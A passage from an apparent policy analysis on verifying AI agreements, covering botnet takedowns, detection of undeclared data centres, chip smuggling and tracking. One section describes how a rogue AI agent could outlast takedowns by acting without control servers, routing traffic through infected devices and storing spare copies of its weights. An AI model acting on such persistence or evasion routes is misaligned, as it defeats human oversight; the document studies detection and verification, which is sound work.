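Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that researchers first noticed in 2014. It began as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service that installed other criminals' malware. Police took it over in January 2021, after an investigation that lasted two years and involved eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Emotet had several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

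The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that, besides disconnecting the servers, the police replaced the malware stored on some of them with a file of their own. Infected computers were meant to download this file during a routine update, after which Emotet's operators could no longer communicate with them. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. On 25 April 2021, German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

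The Conficker group could not have done this just by registering domains. Conficker's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered them from taking over the botnet, so the group could receive connections from infected machines but could not send them commands.

The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) says the uninstall effectively wiped out the botnet. In mid-November 2021, less than seven months later, researchers found new copies of Emotet spreading.

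Police had arrested two people, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). Whoever was still free evidently had the Emotet program, and another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when several companies disabled 94% of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the next 11 months.

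The police file also did not remove any other malware from victims' computers. Emotet used to install TrickBot, so some of the machines on which TrickBot installed Emotet in November may well have been old Emotet victims. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites research suggesting that the Conti ransomware gang, which had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks, played a large part in bringing it back.

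The new botnet was much smaller at first. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries between mid-November and early March, or roughly 1,200 new bots a day. The rate before the takedown was 5,500 a day, although different investigators made the two counts. The operators had control servers running in November but did not gather many bots until mid-January, about a year after the takedown. The takedown therefore seems to have suppressed Emotet for about a year and weakened it for longer.

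### A botnet that nobody seems to run

Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet that has infected home routers, video recorders and similar devices since 2019. Each infected device stores the malware, passes it on and keeps a list of 128 others. In late 2023 somebody sent out a kill switch, a program that replaced Mozi on infected devices and stopped its network activity. Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities may have sent it.

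Nearly two years after the kill switch, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 devices infected with Mozi on an average day. Earlier studies had reported 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The studies used different methods, and their figures do not show how far infections fell immediately after the kill switch, but they do show that Mozi was far from gone.

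Mozi seems to survive without anyone maintaining it. Over several months of measurement, Mohammed and colleagues saw no new version of the malware and no new commands. Half of the infections ended within about ten and a half hours, but the worm kept infecting enough devices with old, unpatched flaws to replace the ones it lost.

Even so, the network had a weak point. Only 83 devices stayed active throughout the researchers' mapping, and 71% of the others had at least one of these 83 on their lists. Mohammed and colleagues think removing such well-connected devices could badly damage the network. A botnet without a central controller may therefore still be vulnerable if investigators can identify and access a small number of its machines.

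### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

More recent takedowns have not clearly lasted longer. Lumma Stealer, first seen in late 2022, is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. In May 2025, Microsoft and police in several countries blocked 2,300 of its domains and took over the control panel its customers used, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Lumma's operators said their central server had been wiped remotely but not seized.

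Trend Micro, a security company that tracks attacks on its customers, saw Lumma's infrastructure growing again within weeks. The number of customer accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level over June and July. Later that year, somebody published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members, and Trend Micro reported a marked decline in Lumma's activity as its users moved to rival programs. By Trend Micro's data, exposing the alleged members reduced activity more than blocking the domains had, but activity began to rise in the week of 20 October.

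Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes and similar devices, recovered even faster from early attempts to block it. It grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, and had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025. That month the network company Lumen began cutting off Kimwolf's control servers, but the operators restored service within hours. Lumen blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf servers over four months, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*.

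In March 2026 the US, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which the US Justice Department said had infected more than three million devices between them. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, by the security company Bitsight, found that the action significantly disrupted Aisuru. In May, Canadian police arrested a man they suspected of building and running Kimwolf.

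Kimwolf had a new version within months, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. It gets its commands from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger stored on thousands of computers, so police have no single server to seize. The new version shows that somebody is still developing Kimwolf, but not how many devices they control.

### How long the software ran

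| Software | First seen | Main action | Time between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 | February 2009 | Under three months | Nearly a million machines infected after six years |
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | Six to seven years | Returned in under ten months |
| Mozi | September 2019 | Late 2023 | About four years | About 12,500 devices a day nearly two years later |
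| Lumma Stealer | Late 2022 | May 2025 | About two and a half years | Back to usual activity in about two months |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | March 2026 | About five months | New version later in 2026 |

The "first seen" dates in the table are when researchers noticed the software, and it is often unclear how long it had already been running. Conficker had probably been running for only hours. Software that spreads indiscriminately soon hits a honeypot, so the "find" step of the kill chain is usually quick. The table also leaves out any malware that nobody has noticed, and a program that copied itself to only a few carefully chosen machines would be more likely to go unnoticed.

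Most of the delay came after discovery. Investigators had to map the servers, get legal authority in several countries and act everywhere at about the same time. The Conficker group, which got little help from governments, was quicker partly because its members could block domains without waiting for the police.

### How AI agents would differ

Cutting off control might achieve much less against a rogue AI agent than against a botnet. Conficker's infected machines did little except spread while they waited for orders. An agent that could plan for itself would not need orders, so it might carry on even if investigators seized every server it reported to. Short of shutting down the internet, they would have to find and clear the infected machines one by one. Mozi also runs without a controller, but it can only repeat a fixed set of attacks, and the newest flaw it uses dates from 2022. A capable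 agent might find new flaws, or change its behaviour once it noticed that investigators were removing copies.

An agent's need for hardware would help the searchers. Mozi runs on a home router, but a large AI model cannot. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Just holding it in memory would take 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and sending it over a 100-megabit connection would take about 22 hours. There are many millions of neglected home computers and routers. Far fewer machines could run such a model, and the owners of those machines are more likely to notice that someone else is using them. Running copies of a large model would therefore be less likely to linger on neglected machines as Conficker did. A smaller model could run on many more machines but would probably be less capable.

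The agent could still route its traffic through ordinary infected devices to hide where it was running. It could also keep spare copies of its weights on any with enough disk space, so that it could restart after a takedown.

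## Undeclared data centres

A data centre stays in one place for years, so searchers have far more time to find it than they had with missile launchers. It also uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which its owner must remove. But many ordinary buildings do the same on a smaller scale, so the chance of finding an undeclared site depends heavily on its size and on how hard its owner tried to disguise it. Almost all the evidence comes from sites whose owners were not hiding them.

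### What gives a site away

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group surveys large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The first is cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top. The second is rows of backup generators, mostly diesel, beside the building. The third is a nearby substation, where power comes in from the grid. A warehouse can be just as big, but analysts will usually see only lorries and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

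A data centre is easier to spot during construction than in operation, because building work changes a large area of ground over many months. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a free satellite image with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of a new data centre on 14 October 2024, a day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Satellite images can therefore show that a statement about a known site is false. But the analyst was looking back at a place the developer had already named, which is much easier than finding the site before it was announced.

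Public records can also help searchers find undeclared data centres. In the US, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the paperwork gives their number and capacity. In Memphis, Tennessee, local officials had offered the AI company xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial photographs commissioned in 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. A government breaking a treaty would be unlikely to publish its permits, so searchers abroad would have to rely more on images, intercepted messages and informants.

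### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI's staff usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The news had narrowed the search from a whole country to one county.

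After finding a data centre, one group of researchers estimates its power from its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units, work out how much heat each can remove from the number and size of its fans, and adjust for heat that does not come from the computers. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They think their estimates of computing power use are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. The model can be badly wrong if they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

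In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its survey of data centres covered 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, its estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The survey now includes 96 data centres, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts.

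A threefold rise in 13 months is impressive for a group that works mostly from public sources, but neither percentage is a detection rate. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, on the US, and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, so a missing site may be one that nobody has looked for yet. But many owners had announced their sites, so the survey is poor evidence of what searchers would find if owners wanted to hide them.

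The unmapped remainder is also far larger than anyone hiding a data centre would need. If power use is roughly proportional to computing power, 46% coverage leaves about 18 gigawatts unaccounted for, and the ends of the interval give 4 and 35 gigawatts. Even 4 gigawatts is 400 times the power of a 10-megawatt site. The survey would have to be very nearly complete before anyone could learn much about secret sites from a gap in it, and Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts.

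### How small a site searchers can find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre must be for each detection method to miss it, assuming at first that the owner isn't trying to hide it. The answer depends largely on how the data centre is cooled.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
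| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks odd. Three per cent is still a lot of buildings, and analysts would have to pick out the ones with far more cooling than a building their size needs. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the equipment looks ordinary, and a container with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside.

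Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. An electricity company can easily notice a constant 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also have such loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, buildings with similar loads include cold stores and large hospitals. Searches work best when they combine electricity records with overhead images, because a building that looks normal from above may still have unusual electricity use. However, the electricity company has to cooperate, and a foreign one probably won't.

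Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt limit from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to detect data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

A single test this small proves very little. If the program had recognised all of 20 large sites, for example, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Missing four out of four small sites is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 50%. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. As with military vehicles, the false-alarm rate matters too. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

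The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about large sites. In a report that concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, it says analysts may be unable to identify even these from scratch because the buildings can be too generic. Its view differs partly because recognising a data centre in an image is much easier than deciding which buildings in a country to examine. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering a million square kilometres would cost at least $15 million, which a government could easily afford. But a person or program would then have to search all the images, and the federation describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

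A well-funded government could probably find most undisguised sites above 10 megawatts, since cooling towers and new substations are hard to miss once someone is looking at the right place. This is a judgement about what a search could do, and Epoch AI, which has come closest to running one, usually starts from a tip.

### What a site of each size could do

Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on what a smaller site could achieve. The time a training run takes is the number of operations it requires, divided by the number of chips times the speed at which each one works. An H100 can perform at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Suppose it averages 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Then 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in

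10²⁶ / (10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

With 1,000 chips the same run would take about eight years. The table gives the times for other combinations.

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
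| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. A site small enough to avoid satellite detection would have to run for more than eight years to exceed the loosest limit, but 1,000 chips with ordinary-looking cooling could exceed the strictest in a month. The same satellite sensors could therefore be adequate for enforcing the loosest limit but nearly useless for enforcing the strictest.

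In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier. By the calculation above, an undeclared site at the limit of detection could have done the computation to train any of these models in less than ten months. A group with 10,000 chips could not necessarily have built the same models, because it would also have needed Anthropic's methods, and more chips or more time for the experiments that come before a final run.

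The calculation also somewhat overstates how long the searchers would have. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. At the same 40%, that would cut the 290 days to about 145 and the eight years to four.

Newer chips make detection harder still because they provide more computing power per megawatt, while what satellites can detect depends on a site's power and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or about 7,700 chips per 10 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the OpenAI and Oracle data centre in Abilene, Texas, provides 1.02 million H100-equivalents from 824 megawatts, or about 12,400 per 10 megawatts. A site of the same size and cooling can therefore hold around 60% more computing power than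 one built with H100s.

Running models and researching algorithms take far fewer chips than training. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model runs on 13 H100s, a container with 100 could run seven copies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But promising ideas often fail at larger scale, and testing them there takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to find.

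### Hiding a large site

An owner could hide a data centre in several ways that the figures for undisguised sites don't account for. The owner could generate electricity on site, so that no electricity company has a record of the load. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could perhaps power even 100,000 H100s covertly. Or the owner could put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and has large cooling equipment. Even some lawful data centres are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. However, the design is becoming less practical as chips get hotter.

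An operator could also build a data centre underground. Satellite images might show the digging, but it would be hard to distinguish from work on a mine or some other tunnel. Ground-vibration sensors could detect the cooling machinery, but they have to be close to the site, and damping the vibrations might prevent detection. The sensors are more useful for checking a suspected location than for finding one.

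An undeclared data centre still has to release its heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful details of data centres. Thermal images would help most when the building is supposed to be empty or is registered as a warehouse, and much less when the data centre is disguised as a steelworks, which would be expected to give off a lot of heat.

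Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They say nobody has studied active concealment enough to be confident either way. The number of AI chips missing from the records sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden site.

Owners can also hide the work by spreading it across smaller sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips have as much computing power as one of 10,000, and none of them would have unusual cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers are getting better at training one model across several places, which makes both satellite searches and inspections less effective. But more sites give searchers more chances to find one. If they had a 5% chance of finding each site,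 independently, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which might be enough to expose the project. The sites would also have to exchange training data over outside networks, where eavesdroppers could reach it more easily than inside a single data centre.

### Underwater sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts, while a large training cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much.

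Cables can carry that much power and seawater can remove the heat, so the worst problem is maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for instance by unplugging and reconnecting a network cable, which they cannot do in a sealed steel capsule under 35 metres of water. A state could install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays, but Teague and colleagues think it would do this only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

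If the state did manage it, the running site would be very hard to detect. Consider the example of a cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat, which mixes through the top ten metres of the sea. A current of 0.17 metres a second would carry about 170 cubic metres of water past the cluster every second. Warming each cubic metre by one degree takes about 4 megajoules, so the water would warm by about 0.3°C. That is within the natural variation in sea temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further. In still water such as a lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so the owner would have to avoid calm, sheltered places.

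Sound is a slightly better clue. The transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local mains supply, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. SOSUS, the US Navy's Cold War listening network, would not help much in such shallow water. Searchers would probably have to place microphones inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Even then, ships, offshore platforms and wind farms produce the same hum, so the searchers would have to send an underwater vehicle to look at the source.

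Searchers would have a much better chance while the site was being built. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables required. Searchers could track these ships by comparing transponder records with radar images, as they do with other ships. The capsules would have to come from the few shipyards that can build pressure hulls. Tracking ships would fail if the state laid its cables before anyone began watching, although later repair visits might reveal the site.

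Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. Technicians can walk into an underground data centre, and an ordinary-looking industrial building is even easier to use, because chips and staff can arrive without attracting attention. This is only partly reassuring, because a competent cheat would probably choose a site where construction is harder to notice.

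### People who know

A large project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With a staff of 20, it would be 18%.

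The 1% figure is invented. The staff would also not be independent, because a government running a secret programme would choose loyal people and watch them closely. As AI models do more of the engineering, a project might need few people beyond its leaders and the technicians who maintain the building.

Governments could give people more reason to report undeclared data centres. Scher suggests copying a scheme in which a US financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. The scheme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone living under a hostile government, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money. Informants are especially valuable because just one can identify a building that analysts would never have singled out from satellite images.

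### Combining the methods

The optimistic case is that a cheat would have to get past many methods at once. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
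- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

If each layer had only a 40% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, all six together would have a 95% chance.

That figure is too high for a hidden data centre today. Inspectors can only attach power meters to buildings they have found, so the technical layers deal with hidden sites by other means, such as tracking every chip from the factory onwards or building chips that block forbidden work. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and tracking would also have to cover millions of existing chips. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. If three of them each had a 40% chance of detecting a hidden site, and they were independent, the combined chance would be 78%. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can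 also coach its staff for interviews. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites only as supplements, because a determined violator could get around them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion after making deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special hardware in data centres and setting up a shared data centre that both sides had checked. Satellites and spies can show broadly what another country is doing, such as how much it is investing in chips and power, but finding out what the chips are computing requires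 that country's help.

Where inspectors have access, hiding a training run can make it much slower. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to recognise training from a data centre's electricity use, and tests attempts to disguise it. The most successful disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. With that much extra computing, the 290-day run on 10,000 chips would take about 560 days. Good monitoring of declared sites would therefore give a cheat more reason to build an undeclared one, and Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

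Cooperation matters for undeclared sites too, because outside evidence will often be ambiguous. A small building with large cooling towers might be a secret data centre or a dairy, and the surest way to find out is to send someone inside. Refusing a visit would look suspicious but prove nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by letting its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. According to Scher, no member has ever used that power.

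## AI chips that drop out of the records

A hidden data centre needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. A government could track these chips from the factory to their owners and look for any that are missing. This could work even for sites too small to spot in satellite images or electricity records. But a gap in the records shows only that chips are missing, and someone still has to find out where they went.

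### From the factory to the owner

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from these firms into a monitored facility, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be so large and complex.

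Past leaks suggest that inspectors would have to find out who was really behind each chip order, and count components as well as finished chips. The US has barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying advanced chips made with American technology since 2019. Huawei allegedly got around this by ordering through another Chinese company, according to MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei also stockpiled memory and chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips, before US controls on them took effect.

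Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

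Most of those million chips are probably doing ordinary work for companies that nobody has catalogued. The limit also assumes that the recorded owners still have their chips and use them where they say they do. A government could move some of the 15.7 million traced chips into a secret building without changing the ownership records.

Even if the limit is right, it is very loose. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, by the previous section's arithmetic. Investigators would have to locate all but 0.05% of the 20.2 million to rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips through accounting alone.

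### Chips smuggled into China

Chip smuggling into China is a good test of how well governments and companies notice missing chips. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules require exporters to trace the eventual users, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips in cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged for 2024 and 2025. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of it from two cases.

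In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million in servers that reached China, though it alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A chip registry would allow the same kind of comparison, which here left about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. The comparison could not show where those processors were, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

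Other cases are smaller, and their methods can be ordinary. Smugglers have used overseas shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS also reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of servers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes eight smuggling networks whose members had shown journalists evidence of deals worth more than $100 million each. Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one broker's 2,400 H100s because the order was so large, but Epoch AI still includes those chips in its count of smuggling cases.

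Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total, including unreported smuggling. The first starts with the alleged cases, allows for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and then scales up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a 90% range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is about 530,000, lower than the 1.1 million that dividing 282,000 by 25% would give, because many of the alleged chips may not have reached China.

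The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The public allegations add up to a little under half of that estimate, but some of them may be wrong, so this share is not a detection rate.

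Other estimates are similar. Two CNAS analysts estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed the same method for its count of sellers.

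ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also made a more independent check on China's total computing power. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled ones and those rented abroad, while another estimated how many chips China's AI companies would need for their work. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten.

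The smuggling record is discouraging, but no one kept a full registry of chips at the time. Smugglers were also easier to find in some ways than a secret government project would be. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and journalists can call them. Catching a regular smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments, whereas a government that took its chips all at once would have no earlier shipments to expose.

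### Checking where a chip is

Remote location checks could improve the records. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away.

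The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's key and answered from a computer in the right place. It also gives only a rough location, enough to show that a chip has left the country but not which building it is in. A smuggler could disconnect the chips, although it would be a warning sign if a large number stopped responding at once.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that current hardware lacks these checks, and that manufacturers cannot add them to chips that don't already have suitable firmware. Many existing chips would therefore stay outside the system for the rest of their working lives. In the US, a congressional committee has urged lawmakers to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Senate has passed a different bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who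 report export violations.

A related proposal, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed its licence. If it worked, a government could disable missing chips without finding them. Offline licensing too would need chips with the right hardware or firmware.

### How much a government could divert

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development. Under its "Plan A", they take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains that most chips are in data centres too big to hide and that inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. They would find about 98.5%.

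A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the US getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the US also carries out its side of the plan competently. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the median as about 0.5%, which in the scenario is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The full range would be roughly 300,000 to 4.2 million.

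In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses about 100 million for AI research. The project therefore progresses much more slowly than the rest of the world, although it can copy any methods that leak. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that it could use 38% of the world's progress if all AI research were public, and 7% if developers guarded their algorithms closely. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

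The same co-author estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the official one or is on course to, and a chance of about 50% that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years.

If the world had 300 million AI chips, half a per cent of them would be 1.5 million. That many H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 20 days, enough to reach the loosest training limit in the draft treaties. As the world builds more chips, inspectors would have to account for a larger share of them to rule out a hidden site of a given size. With 300 million chips, they would have to account for 99.997% to rule out a site of 10,000.

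The supplement's estimate also assumes that the US would do much better than it has so far. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's computing power, about six times the supplement's median. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the smuggling took years, some of it has come to light, and Plan A would impose much stricter controls. But a government planning to cheat could start with chips already smuggled in.

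In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling the plan "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat, because the two countries would still have to trust the inspectors, their equipment and the initial declarations. Those declarations are supposed to cover about 99% of AI computing power. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own account, many of the verification systems do not exist yet. The reliance on declarations seems a serious problem for the estimate as well as for the politics, since a false starting inventory could hide chips from every later check.

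Another objection is that chip counts could become irrelevant. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that published research would probably lead to a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, but if the first reader is right, even the low end of the 0.1 to 1.4% range could be far too much.

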